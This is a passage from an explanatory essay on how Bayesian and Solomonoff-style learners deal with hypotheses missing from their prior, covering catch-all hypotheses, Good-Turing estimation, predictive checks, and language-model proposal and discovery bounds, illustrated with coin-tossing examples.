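M's incomputability might be acceptable if M were the best possible method of learning, but Sterkenburg finds a flaw in the argument that it is. The argument is that, on any sequence, M's total log loss exceeds that of any semi-computable rival by at most a constant. But to predict, a learner needs the probability of the next symbol given the past, which is one value of M divided by another. The approximations to both values rise as the computation runs, so their ratio can rise or fall, and it is not semi-computable. It is only computable in the limit, meaning that the estimates eventually settle but may move in either direction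 first. If that is enough to count as a learner, M must be compared with every other method that is computable in the limit, and another diagonal construction shows that none of these is best. Moving to still less computable methods doesn't help.

Putnam thought that science could get around his argument. Scientists can accept the first proposed hypothesis that fits all the data so far, and they will end up with the true one if someone proposes it. Sterkenburg, building on work by Kevin Kelly and others, replies that this depends on where the proposals come from. No program can list all the computable hypotheses, so a source that supplied them all would be incomputable too. And if scientists may draw on an outside source of hypotheses, so may a Bayesian. I find this reply convincing, and it leaves both sides needing to explain how anyone comes up with hypotheses.

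M also omits processes that no program can generate. Sterkenburg points out that ruling them out is an assumption about the world.

### Does the programming language matter?

A program's length depends on the language it is written in. One universal machine can run another's programs using a translator of c bits, so changing the language changes the length of the shortest program for a given hypothesis by at most about c bits. This constant is easy to ignore because it doesn't depend on the hypothesis or on the amount of data.

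The choice of programming language affects how quickly the agent recognizes a fair coin. If the coin is fair, the log odds of the fair-coin hypothesis over a bias of 0.6 rise by about 0.0204 per toss on average. Each extra bit in the fair-coin program lowers those odds by ln 2 ≈ 0.693, which takes about 34 tosses to make up. If a perverse choice of language added a thousand bits to the program, the agent would need about 34,000 more tosses.

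Choosing a machine amounts to choosing a prior, as Sterkenburg puts it. Ebtekar and colleagues cite a result by Jan Leike and Marcus Hutter that universal priors can distribute their probability arbitrarily over the sequences of any given length. We therefore can't infer a prior's forecasts for the next hundred tosses from the fact that it is universal.

Ebtekar and colleagues propose basing the choice on the information the agent already has. Their machine can look up all of that information, so a program counts as short if it is short when it can use those lookups. For someone with an internet connection, a short program can produce *Hamlet* by downloading it. They prove that a rival can beat this predictor by at most a constant plus the amount of information about the data that the rival's code contains and the agent lacked. They also prove that no small program can reliably create such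 information.

This makes the choice of language much less arbitrary, but it puts no limit on computing time. Ebtekar and colleagues remark that, with infinite computation, even Plato might have discovered the transformer, the network design behind current language models. An agent with finite time would spend most of its effort finding the right program among the short ones.

### An open number of categories

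Statisticians often settle for something more modest than all computable hypotheses. The Dirichlet process is a prior for sorting items into categories when nobody knows how many categories there are. After n items, the next one belongs to a new category with probability

a / (n + a)

and to an existing category with m members with probability m/(n + a). The constant a, chosen in advance, sets how readily the agent expects something new. With a = 1 and n = 9, the chance of a new category is 1/10, or 0.1. After 99 items it is 0.01. It keeps shrinking but never so fast that new categories stop appearing: with a = 1, the agent expects about 2.9 categories among the first ten items and about 7.5 among the first thousand.

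A new category gets its content from a base distribution, which the statistician also chooses in advance. Imagine a bag of coins of various kinds, each kind with its own bias. If the base distribution covers all biases, the agent can discover a kind of coin with a bias near 0.5 that it had never listed. If the base distribution allows only 0.3 and 0.6, every new kind will have one of those two biases, however many kinds there are. In either case, the agent cannot discover a kind that alternates between heads and tails, because the form of the categories is fixed even though their number is open.

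The chance of something new also takes no account of how varied the items have been. After nine items it is 0.1 whether they all fell into one category or into nine different ones. (Good-Turing estimation, by contrast, relies on how many categories have turned up exactly once.)

### Theories that generate hypotheses

A hierarchical Bayesian model lets the form vary too. *The Structure and Dynamics of Scientific Theories* (Henderson, Goodman and colleagues, 2010) uses such models to describe how science changes. General theories, which philosophers sometimes call paradigms, occupy the upper levels, and more specific hypotheses occupy the lower ones. A theory makes some of the hypotheses beneath it more probable than others, and evidence about those hypotheses can change the theory. *Framework theories in science* (Henderson, 2010) argues that the same Bayesian principles can govern how we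 assess both general theories and specific hypotheses.

For example, suppose an agent gives 99% probability to the theory that a device is a coin with a fixed bias, with all biases equally likely. It gives the other 1% to the theory that the first toss has an even chance of heads and the device then has a fixed chance of switching sides after each toss, with all such chances equally likely. The agent then sees H T H T H T H T H T.

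- The coin theory gives this sequence a probability of 5! × 5!/11! = 1/2,772, averaging over all biases.
- The switching theory gives it 1/2 × 1/10 = 1/20, averaging over all chances of switching.

The evidence favours switching by about 139 to 1, enough to overcome prior odds of 99 to 1 against it. The agent now gives the switching theory a probability of about 58%. It has changed its paradigm in ten tosses, and the specific hypotheses it now favours include high chances of switching that it did not have to consider one by one.

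A Dirichlet process can't do this with coins alone, and Henderson and colleagues suggest that hierarchical models help with the Bayesian's problem of new theories. I think they help with part of it, because a general theory can supply specific hypotheses that nobody has written down, and evidence can then lead the agent to one it had never explicitly considered. But both theories were already in the prior before the first toss.

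### Training a network towards the universal prior

A well-trained network predicts as if its training distribution were its prior, so one could try to give it Solomonoff's prior by training it on the outputs of random programs. Grau-Moya and colleagues did this in 2024. They wrote random programs in a language with seven instructions, ran each for up to 1,000 steps, and trained several kinds of network to predict the outputs, which were up to 256 symbols long. These limits made the prior computable but left out programs that need more time or space.

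Larger networks predicted better, and all of them beat a loose benchmark calculated from the programs that had produced the data. Transformers also gained a little accuracy on 15 other tasks, such as arithmetic and reversing strings. In a separate experiment, Grau-Moya and colleagues trained networks on simpler random sources, for which the exact Bayesian predictor is known. The largest transformer matched it on sequences of the training length but failed on sequences four times as long. The researchers say they cannot guarantee that their networks have Solomonoff's universality.

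Such a network would encounter only a small share of the prior's programs in training and would have to generalise to the rest. Each network was trained on 500,000 batches of 128 sequences, or 64 million sequences in all. A 40-bit program, the length of five typed characters, has a weight of 2^−40 under the universal prior, so it would turn up about once in 17,000 training runs. Ebtekar and colleagues note that training on samples from a universal prior still allows arbitrary behaviour on new inputs, so when a network does well on them, this must be partly due to its own biases.

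Ebtekar and colleagues report that Aditya Cowsik and others extended the method in 2026 by letting the generator of random programs evolve alongside the network. *PRECOCIAL* (2026) includes a reimplementation of pretraining on random programs, followed by further training on puzzles. Pretraining raised scores from 0.021 to 0.154 on the 8-puzzle, a sliding-tile game, and from 0.010 to 0.049 on Sokoban, a game of pushing boxes. On Blocksworld, which involves restacking blocks, scores were zero with and without pretraining. Networks therefore do learn something reusable from random programs, but the scores are still low.

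Others argue that ordinary language models are already approaching such a prior. *Large Language Models as Computable Approximations to Solomonoff Induction* (2025) constructs a prior from a language model, shows that it never exceeds M(x), and claims that it approaches M(x) as the training loss falls. The inequality is weak support, because a prior built from any subset of the programs would satisfy it, even if that subset left out nearly all of them.

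A low training loss is weaker support than it seems, too. Li and Teng (2026), in *Approximate Solomonoff Induction*, ask what happens to Solomonoff's guarantee when a predictor is nearly optimal. Let its average loss exceed the ideal by η bits. Averaged over environments drawn from the training prior, the extra squared error is at most η ln 2, which is tiny. But for a single environment with prior weight w, the extra error can be as large as some multiple of η/w. (They used AI tools to draft the proofs, which they then checked and revised.)

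The construction uses an opening that is very rare in training, with probability q, and a predictor that gives 50/50 forecasts for the next N symbols of one particular continuation. This raises the average loss in training by at most qN bits. In an environment that always produces that sequence, all N forecasts are bad. If q is 2^−30 and η is a hundredth of a bit, N can be more than ten million. The total squared error is then above five million, whereas the ideal predictor's bound for a program of 30 bits is about 21.

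This is a worst case, and a real network need not behave so badly. But the reason for using a universal prior was to cover hypotheses that hardly ever come up, and those are the ones on which a good average score tells us least. Li and Teng show that raising a family's share of the training data improves the guarantee for that family, which requires someone to know in advance which family will matter. (The effect of more varied training tasks is a separate, experimental question.)

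### Guarantees without the truth in the prior

*Embedded Agency* (2019) uses "realizability" for the assumption that the prior gives the true environment some probability. Without it, a Bayesian agent still has one guarantee: its total log loss exceeds that of any hypothesis h by at most log(1/π(h)), where π(h) is the prior probability of h. The two-hypothesis agent therefore loses at most one bit more than someone who was sure of 0.6 from the start. But if the coin is fair, the guarantee doesn't limit how much worse the agent does than someone who knew that. Two research programmes look for better guarantees.

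The first is logical induction, originally a theory of how to assign probabilities to mathematical claims not yet proved or refuted. *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2017) treats an agent's probabilities as prices. A share in a claim pays $1 if the claim is true and nothing otherwise. If the agent gives the claim a probability of 50%, anyone may buy or sell shares in it at 50 cents. Roughly, the agent is a logical inductor if no trader can make unlimited profits while risking a limited amount and using a strategy that runs in polynomial time (reasonably fast, by computer scientists' standards).

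Suppose a share pays $1 if a sentence is true, and an agent prices every sentence of the form "the nth digit of π is even" at 60 cents, long before working out the digit. About half the known digits are even, so a trader who keeps selling these shares makes about 10 cents on each, on average. If the pattern continues, the profit grows without limit, so a logical inductor can't leave its prices there. The trader needs only a rule for exploiting this kind of mistake, not a theory of π or a complete hypothesis about the world. The agent can therefore correct the mistake without having the true hypothesis in advance.

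Garrabrant and colleagues prove that logical inductors learn to anticipate facts before they can prove them and, given enough time to compute, can also learn from empirical data. Logical inductors can be computable, so Putnam's construction applies to them: for each one, there are computable patterns whose next item it never learns to predict. The logical induction criterion allows this because it only rules out errors that a fast trader could exploit without limit.

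The guarantee applies only in the long run, so prices on any particular day may be poor. It also covers only the sentences of a given formal language. If an agent's language cannot express a possibility, the agent has no price for it that traders could correct.

Infra-Bayesianism, which Vanessa Kosoy and a co-author writing as Diffractor introduced in 2020, allows a hypothesis to be a set of probability distributions instead of the single distribution used in ordinary Bayesianism. The agent judges an action by its worst expected result over the set. A hypothesis can therefore describe one aspect of the world and leave the rest open. *Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making* (2025), for instance, describes hypotheses that make a prediction about one recommended action in each situation and none about the alternatives.

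Suppose the agent hypothesizes that the coin's bias is between 0.4 and 0.6. A ticket that pays a dollar on heads is worth at least 40 cents under every bias in that range, and so is a ticket on tails, so the agent will pay up to 40 cents for either. If the coin is fair, the agent makes money on average from every ticket it buys, even though it never singled out 0.5. The two-hypothesis Bayesian, by contrast, ended up willing to pay 60 cents for a ticket worth 50.

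When the agent has several such sets to choose between, it seeks a bound on its regret, the amount by which its total reward falls short of what it could have secured if it had known which set was correct. *Imprecise Multi-Armed Bandits* (2024) gives upper and lower bounds on this regret for problems in which an agent chooses repeatedly among several options.

An agent this cautious misses opportunities. It would turn down a 45-cent ticket on the fair coin, even though that is a good buy. It also still needs a correct hypothesis, though a much vaguer one than a Bayesian needs. If the coin's bias is 0.9 and none of the agent's sets includes that value, the guarantee no longer holds, and the theory does not explain where a new set would come from.

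## Allowing for a missing hypothesis and noticing the gap

An agent with limited time and memory will leave something out of its prior, however wide the prior is. The simplest precaution is to add the hypothesis that none of the others is true, which philosophers call the catch-all. The coin agent, for example, could give biases of 0.3 and 0.6 a probability of 0.45 each and keep the remaining 0.1 for "something else".

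Salmon (1990), in *The Appraisal of Theories*, credits the name to Abner Shimony, who used it in 1970. The statistician Leonard Savage had already proposed the same idea in a discussion published in 1962, which Mayo (2014) transcribes in *G.A. Barnard*. Savage's example was the question "What is the melting point of californium?" Allowing any temperature as an answer seems to cover every case, but the metal might turn straight from solid to gas or behave like glass. He thought one could always complete such a list of answers by adding "something else", usually with a very small probability.

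George Barnard, another statistician, asked for the probability that a penny lands heads if "something else" is true, and got no number in reply.

### The missing likelihood

An agent needs an answer to Barnard's question before it can condition. The coin agent has given the catch-all, C, a probability of 0.1, but Bayes' rule also requires P(E | C), the probability of the tosses, E, if the coin is something the agent hasn't thought of. P(E) depends on that number too. After a particular sequence of 100 tosses with 50 heads, the catch-all's posterior could be almost anything:

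| Meaning of "something else" | Posterior probability of the catch-all |
|---|---|
| A coin with two heads | 0 |
| A coin of unknown bias, all biases equally likely | 18% |
| A fair coin | 63% |
| A device that always produces exactly this sequence | almost 100% |

In Salmon's example, an astronomer in Galileo's time who compared only Ptolemy's system with Copernicus's would have left out Tycho Brahe's, in which the Sun circles the Earth and the other planets circle the Sun. Tycho's system fits both the phases of Venus that Galileo saw and the lack of any visible yearly shift in the stars, which Copernicus could explain only by placing the stars enormously far away. To work out how probable these observations were on "neither Ptolemy nor Copernicus", the astronomer would have had to know about Tycho's system and every theory still to come. Salmon calls the likelihood on such a catch-all hypothesis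 "utterly intractable".

His solution is to compare theories only with each other. P(E) is the same for every hypothesis, so it cancels when we divide one posterior by another. The odds for 0.6 over 0.3 are 794 to 1 after the hundred tosses, whatever likelihood the catch-all has. Dennis Lindley had similarly treated a posterior as conditional on there being nothing new in the 1962 discussion.

Barnard objected that we can't compare such probabilities if they rest on different lists of hypotheses. Suppose two agents each give even odds to a bias of 0.5 and one alternative, which is 0.6 for the first agent and 0.3 for the second. After 50 heads in 100 tosses, the first agent gives the fair coin a probability of 88.5%, and the second gives it 99.98%. The statistician Egon Pearson suggested, apparently as a joke, that you start out knowing the probabilities are conditional and "when you come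 to the answer you forget about it".

Ignoring the catch-all can be harmful even when its prior is tiny, as Fitelson and Thomason (2008) show in *Bayesians sometimes cannot ignore even very implausible theories*. Their example is an urn of 10^15 labelled balls. Under theory A, which has a probability of about one half, one ball is labelled Z and the rest are labelled A. Under each of theories B to Y, one ball is labelled Z and the rest have that theory's own letter. Under theory Z, which has a prior of only about 1.5 × 10^−8, every ball is labelled Z.

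Now someone draws a Z. If we leave out theory Z, the probability of theory A stays at one half, because every remaining theory made the draw equally improbable. If we include it, the probability of theory A drops to about 3 × 10^−8, and theory Z is almost certainly true. (Fitelson and Thomason print 3 × 10^−7, which seems to be a slip.)

They conclude that we can safely ignore unknown theories only if we are certain that none of them explains the evidence, or if at least one known theory made the evidence reasonably probable.

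### De Canson's defence

Many philosophers have concluded that the catch-all is defective and that Bayesianism must change to avoid it. The most popular change is to define an agent's probabilities only over the possibilities it has thought of, and to add new ones as it thinks of them.

De Canson (2024), in *The Nature of Awareness Growth*, argues that no change is needed and defends what she calls orthodox Bayesianism. On this view, an agent's probabilities obey the usual axioms and change by conditioning, and a probability of one means certainty. The whole space of possibilities corresponds to what is necessarily true, regardless of what the agent has thought of.

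Suppose someone who has never heard of short stories receives a wrapped book and wonders whether it is a novel or a collection of poems. A book isn't necessarily either one, so the probability axioms require her to have a probability for its being neither. This catch-all hypothesis is just the negation of "it is a novel or a collection of poems", and she needs it whether or not she ever learns of other kinds of books.

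When she does hear of short stories, "neither" splits into "short stories" and "something else still". Her awareness has grown by refinement, as it would if she learned to divide poems into verse and prose poems. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy likewise splits a newly discovered disease off from "some disease not on the list". If we follow de Canson, adding 0.5 to a list of 0.3, 0.6 and "something else" is also a refinement.

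De Canson then argues that we can judge the probability of a hypothesis even if we don't know its content. If the recipient knows that her friend loves experimental literature, she has good reason to expect something other than a novel or poems. A physicist who knows how many past theories failed may reasonably expect that the correct one hasn't been formulated yet. Ordinary hypotheses can be just as obscure. A layperson who hears that the candidates in fundamental physics are supersymmetry and quantum gravity understands neither any better than "some other theory", but she needn't exclude them from her reasoning.

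Romanovskiy's (2022) master's thesis at the University of Amsterdam, *A-ha, I hadn't thought of that*, responds to an earlier version of de Canson's work, but some of its arguments also apply to the later version. Some people understand the Standard Model of particle physics even if a layperson doesn't, but nobody understands the theories that physicists have yet to formulate, so nobody can judge how simple they are or how well they fit with the rest of physics. Romanovskiy accepts that the record of failed theories can justify a high prior for the catch-all in fundamental physics, but doubts that anything comparable exists for a question such as where syphilis came from.

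The likelihood is a bigger problem than the prior. Romanovskiy takes a favourable example from the philosopher Sherrilyn Roush. If the hypothesis is that Mary is pregnant, the catch-all is that she isn't, and the likelihood of a positive test is the test's false-positive rate. But "some theory other than the Standard Model" doesn't imply any probability for seeing a given particle decay in the Large Hadron Collider.

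De Canson's examples mostly concern priors. Someone who bought the coin in a joke shop could reasonably give "something else" a high prior, but knowing where the coin came from wouldn't settle whether 50 heads in 100 tosses should raise or lower that probability. De Canson suggests that imprecise probabilities, which represent an agent's opinion by a set of probabilities instead of one, may be worth exploring. But if the coin agent allows every likelihood in the table, its posterior for the catch-all ranges from zero to almost 100%, and it has learned nothing about the catch-all from a hundred tosses.

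De Canson therefore shows that an orthodox Bayesian can represent an agent that allows for a missing hypothesis and later thinks of it. To learn from the tosses whether a hypothesis is missing, the agent has to give the catch-all some content. If the agent spreads the 0.1 evenly over all biases, the catch-all's probability rises to 18% after 50 heads in 100 tosses and to more than 99.9999% after 500 heads in 1,000. But the catch-all then no longer covers every possibility. For example, it leaves out a device that strictly alternates between heads and tails, which would produce exactly the same posterior as a fair coin with the same number of heads.

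The catch-all also has a limited supply of probability. If each new hypothesis takes half of what is left, an agent that starts with 0.1 in the catch-all will have less than 0.0001 there after ten hypotheses. According to Romanovskiy, John Earman complained in 1992 that later theories would start with too little probability to have much of a chance.

### Whether every list needs a catch-all

Romanovskiy argues that agents may include a catch-all hypothesis but don't always have to. In his main example, Liudmila is wondering where to go for an anniversary dinner. She has thought of Surinamese, Indonesian and Italian restaurants but has forgotten about the Mexican one near her home. If she has an opinion about "somewhere else", a model of her beliefs should include it. If that possibility hasn't crossed her mind, he thinks the model should leave it out.

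The philosopher Michael Strevens pointed out a danger in leaving out the catch-all. If Liudmila's three options have probabilities that sum to one, she ought to bet everything she owns that she will go to one of them. Romanovskiy replies that offering her this bet would make her think of other restaurants, so she would turn it down. So the argument shows only that she should sometimes adopt a catch-all after someone has raised the question.

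De Canson, in *On Algebra Relativisation*, uses a similar bet to argue against the economists' and philosophers' practice of limiting an agent's space to what it can put into words. Under that practice, someone who can name only two film genres, comedy and thriller, would have to bet her life that every film is one or the other. But being unable to name a third genre doesn't mean she believes there isn't one. On De Canson's view, an agent needs a catch-all, even when it isn't thinking about one, unless it positively believes that other genres are impossible.

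Part of the disagreement is that Romanovskiy wants the model to represent the reasoning an agent is actually doing, while de Canson wants it to represent what the agent should be willing to do. But Romanovskiy's reply to the bet works only if somebody describes the bet. Suppose Liudmila leaves the babysitter the numbers of her three restaurants and goes out without her phone. She has bet that her list is complete, and nobody has said anything to make her reconsider. An automated agent may make many bets like this, so its designer has good reason to include a catch-all from the start.

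### Estimating the chance of something new

In some situations, data can supply a probability for the unseen. Suppose a naturalist identifies 100 moths that come to a lamp, and 12 species have each turned up exactly once. The Good-Turing estimate of the chance that the next moth will belong to a new species is

(number of species seen exactly once) / (number of moths) = 12/100 = 0.12

The statistician I. J. Good published the method in 1953 and credited the idea to Alan Turing.

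To see why it works, we can set aside each moth in turn and check whether its species appears among the other 99. For 12 of the 100 moths it doesn't, which suggests a probability of 0.12 that the next moth will belong to a species we haven't seen.

The algebra is also short. Let p_i be the probability that a moth belongs to species i. The chance that exactly one of n moths belongs to it is n p_i (1 − p_i)^(n−1). If N₁ is the number of species seen exactly once, then summing over species and dividing by n gives

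E[N₁] / n = Σ p_i (1 − p_i)^(n−1)

Each term on the right is the chance that the first n − 1 moths all belong to other species and the next one belongs to species i. So N₁/n is, on average, exactly the chance that the next moth after n − 1 is a new species. For n = 100, the average chance of a new species after all n moths is lower by at most 0.004.

The estimate gives the total probability of all the unseen species without identifying any of them. This total is probably shared by more than one species, because a single species with a probability of 0.12 would be missing from a sample of 100 only about three times in a million.

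The derivation assumes that the moths are independent draws from a fixed distribution. That is questionable for moths if the season is changing, and much more so for scientific theories. Scientists propose new theories in response to the failures of old ones, and new instruments change what they can think of. It is also unclear what would count as drawing the same theory twice. If we count each theory only when someone first proposes it, every theory appears exactly once, so the estimate is always 1 simply because we defined each draw as a new theory.

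The method also estimates the chance that the next observation will be of an unseen kind, not the chance that the true hypothesis is missing. Computer scientists call the first quantity the missing mass, and some have used it to derive bounds on the errors of language models. After 100 tosses, the coin agent has seen both heads and tails many times, so the Good-Turing estimate is zero even though the agent still lacks the hypothesis that the coin is fair.

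### Checking hypotheses against the data

Posterior odds won't reveal the gap either, because they compare the listed hypotheses only with each other. Andrew Gelman and Cosma Shalizi argued in 2013 that Bayesians should therefore also compare the data with their fitted model's predictions, which statisticians call a predictive check, and be ready to replace the model if the two disagree.

The coin agent is nearly certain of a bias of 0.6 after 50 heads in 100 tosses. That bias predicts 60 heads on average, with a standard deviation (the typical size of a chance fluctuation) of

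√(100 × 0.6 × 0.4) ≈ 4.9

The observed 50 is about 2 standard deviations too low. This is suspicious, but a coin with a bias of 0.6 will land at least that far from 60 about once in twenty runs of a hundred tosses. After 500 heads in 1,000 tosses, the prediction is 600 with a standard deviation of about 15.5, so the count is about 6.5 standard deviations too low, and the chance of a deviation that large is less than one in a billion. The same 1,000 tosses give odds of 10^29 to 1 for 0.6 over 0.3.

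Romanovskiy discusses an example from Sylvia Wenmackers and Jan-Willem Romeijn that works the same way. A hygiene inspector tests five restaurant dishes for salmonella, and all five are positive. She had thought each dish had a 20% chance of testing positive if the kitchen was breaking the rules and 1% if it wasn't. The results favour rule-breaking by 3.2 million to one. But even a kitchen that breaks the rules would produce five positives only about three times in ten thousand, so she starts to suspect her testing kit is contaminated.

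Checks can raise false alarms. If the coin agent treats 2 standard deviations as a failure, it will reject a true bias of 0.6 in about 5% of runs of 100 tosses. Twenty independent checks at that rate have a 64% chance of raising at least one false alarm. An agent that repeats the check after every toss without making the threshold stricter will eventually raise a false alarm.

They can also miss real gaps. With the same threshold and 100 tosses, the agent detects a fair coin only about 54% of the time. A stricter threshold would reduce the false alarms but miss the fair coin more often. More data would help with both, though small gaps need a lot of it. If the true bias is 0.59, it takes about 9,600 tosses for the expected number of heads to fall 2 standard deviations below what 0.6 predicts.

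More data won't help if the agent checks the wrong feature, and somebody has to think of the right one. Suppose an agent believes that a coin is fair, but the tosses come from the alternating device. It sees 50 heads in 100 tosses, exactly as it expected. But if it counts switches between heads and tails, it finds 99 instead of the expected 49.5, a difference of about 10 standard deviations.

A failed check doesn't show which hypothesis is missing. The agent that expected 60 heads and saw 50 might have a fair coin, an alternating device, or a coin with a bias of 0.8 for the first fifty tosses and 0.2 for the rest. Counting the switches or comparing the two halves would help distinguish these. But the coin might also have a bias of 0.6 after all, with a careless assistant who randomly records one in six heads as tails. The written record would then have exactly the same statistics as a fair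 coin's, so no check on the record could tell the two cases apart, and the agent would have to watch the assistant.

### Detecting a gap in a trained network

An ideal network trained on coins with biases of 0.3 and 0.6 gives heads a probability of 0.5996 after 50 heads in 100 tosses and 0.6000 after 60. A coin with a bias of 0.6 would average 60 heads, and 50 is about 2 standard deviations below that. But the two forecasts are almost identical, so nobody could detect the misfit from the forecast alone.

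An outside observer can still run a predictive check using Aswadi and colleagues' 2026 method for estimating a network's beliefs, in which the network generates tosses from its own predictions. After the network has settled on 0.6, the observer generates many runs of 100 tosses and counts how many contain as few heads as the real data. In principle, the check could also use the network's internal state. The network must keep some running measure of heads against tails to make its forecasts, and someone who could read that measure from its activations could compare it with the value expected under 0.6. Experiments would be needed to determine whether a real network makes any such comparison itself.

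Another approach is to use the network's log loss to measure how surprising the data are. If a network forecasts heads with probability 0.6 and that forecast is correct, its expected total loss over 100 tosses is about 67.3, with a standard deviation of about 2.0. If 50 of the tosses are heads, the loss is about 71.4, which is again about 2 standard deviations from the expected value.

Unusually low losses can signal a missing hypothesis, as high ones can. A coin with two heads produces 100 heads in a row, which gives a loss of only 51.1, the lowest possible for this network. That is about 8 standard deviations below the expected loss for a coin with a bias of 0.6. An alarm that goes off only when the data are improbable would therefore miss the two-headed coin, even though its bias is further from 0.6 than a fair coin's.

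Checking whether the input looks unfamiliar is also not enough. About one in every 190 training sequences of 100 tosses would contain exactly 50 heads, because a coin with a bias of 0.6 occasionally produces that many. A detector of unusual inputs would therefore be unlikely to flag this one. Training several networks and looking for disagreement wouldn't help either if all of them had learned the correct forecast for their training coins, because they would agree on 0.6.

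A forecaster's calibration is also a poor guide here. A forecaster is calibrated if events it gives a 60% probability happen about 60% of the time. The ideal two-coin network is perfectly calibrated on its training distribution, but on a fair coin it soon gives heads a 60% probability even though heads comes up half the time.

Networks that sort inputs into categories can also assign a high probability to one category when none fits. Suppose a network trained to tell handwritten ones from sevens is given the letter K. Its two probabilities have to add up to one, so it cannot output "neither". If the score for "seven" exceeds the score for "one" by z, the softmax function gives "seven" a probability of 1/(1 + e^−z). A difference of 2 gives 88%, and a difference of 10 gives 99.995%. In many networks, the scores change at a constant rate once the input is far enough from the training data in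 a given direction. If the rates for the two categories differ, the probability of one category approaches 100% as the input moves farther in that direction.

A designer could add a third category, "neither", and train it on letters. The network might then recognize a K as "neither", and perhaps other letters too. But training the new category requires examples of "neither", which raises Barnard's question about the penny in another form. If the designer didn't think to include drawings of bicycles, how the network classifies one will depend on how it generalizes from the letters.

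## Producing the missing hypothesis

After an agent finds that neither 0.3 nor 0.6 fits the tosses, it still has to think of 0.5. Probability theory doesn't restrict where the idea comes from. The chemist August Kekulé said that the ring structure of benzene came to him in a dream about a snake biting its own tail. But most problems have far too many candidates to score them all, so how an agent generates them largely determines whether it finds a good one.

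### Random edits to a theory

One method is to start with a bad theory and keep making small random changes. *Theory Learning as Stochastic Search in the Language of Thought* (Ullman, Goodman and Tenenbaum, 2012) uses this method to model how children form theories about everyday things such as magnets. In the model, a theory is a list of laws written in a language of thought, which is a set of mental symbols with rules for combining them.

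In a simplified version of the magnet example, the learner sees which objects stick together. Magnets stick to each other and to nails, but nails don't stick to nails. Nobody tells the learner that there are two hidden kinds of object. The search runs as follows:

1. Start with any theory, such as a single random law.
2. Propose a random edit: add a law, delete one, or change a symbol.
3. Find the assignment of objects to hidden kinds that makes the edited theory fit best.
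4. Score the edited theory by multiplying its prior, which favours short theories, by the likelihood of the observations.
5. Accept the edit if the score goes up. If the score goes down, accept it with a probability equal to the new score divided by the old one.
6. Repeat, gradually becoming less willing to accept a lower score.

Suppose there are three magnets, three nails and four plastic buttons, which make 45 pairs. Twelve pairs stick. The current theory has one law, "Ps stick to Ps". It fits best when P covers the magnets and the nails, and its only error is then to predict that the three pairs of nails stick. The proposed edit adds the law "Ps stick to Qs". With magnets as P and nails as Q, the new theory gets all 45 pairs right.

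If observations are wrong 5% of the time, each mistake divides the likelihood by 19. An extra law that removes three mistakes but divides the prior by 2¹⁰ multiplies the score by 19³/2¹⁰ ≈ 6.7, so the search accepts it. If the search later proposed deleting the law, it would accept the deletion about 15% of the time. Sometimes accepting a worse theory is useful because a better one may be two edits away, with the first edit alone lowering the score.

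The observations play no part in step 2 and affect only which edits survive. The symbol Q has no meaning until the new law gives it one, so in a sense the search has invented the concept of things that stick to magnets but not to each other. But the language allowed such symbols from the start. The theory was already in what Perfors called the latent space, and the search moved it into the explicit one.

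Searching by random edits can also take a very long time. With 20 symbols, there are about 3 × 10^19 strings of length 15. The search will find the right one in a reasonable time only if partly correct theories score better than completely wrong ones.

### A language model as the source of proposals

A language model trained on a lot of code and mathematics proposes sensible edits far more often than a random generator. Many current systems therefore use a language model to propose edits and a separate program to check them.

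AlphaEvolve, which Alexander Novikov and colleagues at Google DeepMind introduced in 2025, uses a language model to improve programs. The user supplies a starting program and a function that scores programs. AlphaEvolve shows the model some earlier programs with their scores and asks for changes. It then runs and scores each changed program and stores the promising ones to use in later prompts. It found a way to multiply two 4 × 4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications, one fewer than a method that follows from Volker Strassen's 1969 work. Novikov and colleagues also tried it on more than 50 open problems in mathematics. It matched the best known result on about three-quarters of them and beat it on about a fifth.

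The scoring function corresponds to steps 3 and 4 in the magnet search. For matrix multiplication, it only has to check that the answer is right and count the multiplications. Nobody has a comparable function for theories of gravity. Even a good scoring function can pick out a true hypothesis only if the language model proposes one.

### Statements seen once in training

*Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data* (Uzunoglu, Revsine and colleagues, 2026) examines which property of a model's training data determines how often the model produces true statements absent from that data. The paper builds on Adam Kalai and Santosh Vempala's 2024 theorem about hallucinations, the false statements that language models produce.

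A monofact is a statement that occurs exactly once in the training data. If each training document contains one statement, the monofact rate μ is the number of monofacts divided by the number of documents, N. This is the Good-Turing estimate from the moth example, applied to true statements instead of moths. A well-calibrated model assigns roughly the right total probability to unseen truths, but it can't distinguish them from unseen falsehoods. Since nearly all unseen statements are false, the model must produce falsehoods at a rate of at least about μ.

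Kalai and Vempala assumed that every unseen statement is equally likely to be true. Uzunoglu and colleagues point out that a model could make a discovery under this assumption only by extraordinary luck, so they split the unseen statements into two groups. The frontier contains the plausible ones, each with a probability between α and β of being true, given the training data. The rest are arbitrary, and almost all are false.

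Suppose that a share F of a model's output lies on the frontier, and that on average these statements have a probability γ of being true. The model can expect γF of its output to be discoveries and (1 − γ)F to be frontier falsehoods, so the exchange rate between them is

discoveries / falsehoods = γ / (1 − γ)

If γ is 0.5, the model produces one falsehood for each discovery. If γ is 0.2, it produces 0.8/0.2, or four. F cancels out of this ratio, so a model that makes frontier conjectures twice as often produces twice as many discoveries and twice as many falsehoods. A model could improve the ratio by making only safe conjectures, but its discoveries would then be less surprising.

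These ratios leave out the arbitrary falsehoods. If γ is 0.2 and half of the model's unseen statements are arbitrary, the model produces about nine falsehoods for each discovery. A fast, reliable checker would make that tolerable, but a laboratory that needs a month to test each statement would spend about ten months of testing on each discovery.

The theorems bound the share of a model's output that it can expect to be discoveries:

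- upper bound: β [ μ + c + √(3 ln(3/δ) / N) ]
- lower bound: α (1 − ρ) [ μ − c − 3e^(−m)/δ − √(6 ln(6/δ) / N) ]

Here c is the model's calibration error, ρ is the arbitrary share of its unseen output, and m measures how rare truths are among the arbitrary statements. Each bound holds with probability 1 − δ. The upper bound follows because a calibrated model can't give the frontier much more probability than the unseen truths have in total, and at most a fraction β of the frontier statements it produces are true. The lower bound comes from reversing this reasoning and subtracting the output that falls outside the frontier.

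For example, take 10,000 training statements, of which 3,000 are monofacts, so μ is 0.3. Let c be 0.05, ρ be 0.5 and δ be 0.05, and suppose every frontier statement has probability 0.2. If m is large, discoveries make up between about 2% and 7.7% of the output. If μ is only 0.1, the upper bound falls to 3.7% and the lower bound drops below zero, so it no longer guarantees any discoveries. Uzunoglu and colleagues acknowledge that α and β are hard to estimate in practice.

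### Testing the link to discovery

Uzunoglu and colleagues then trained two language models, gpt-oss-20b and gemma-3-12b-it, on data with monofact rates from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.1.

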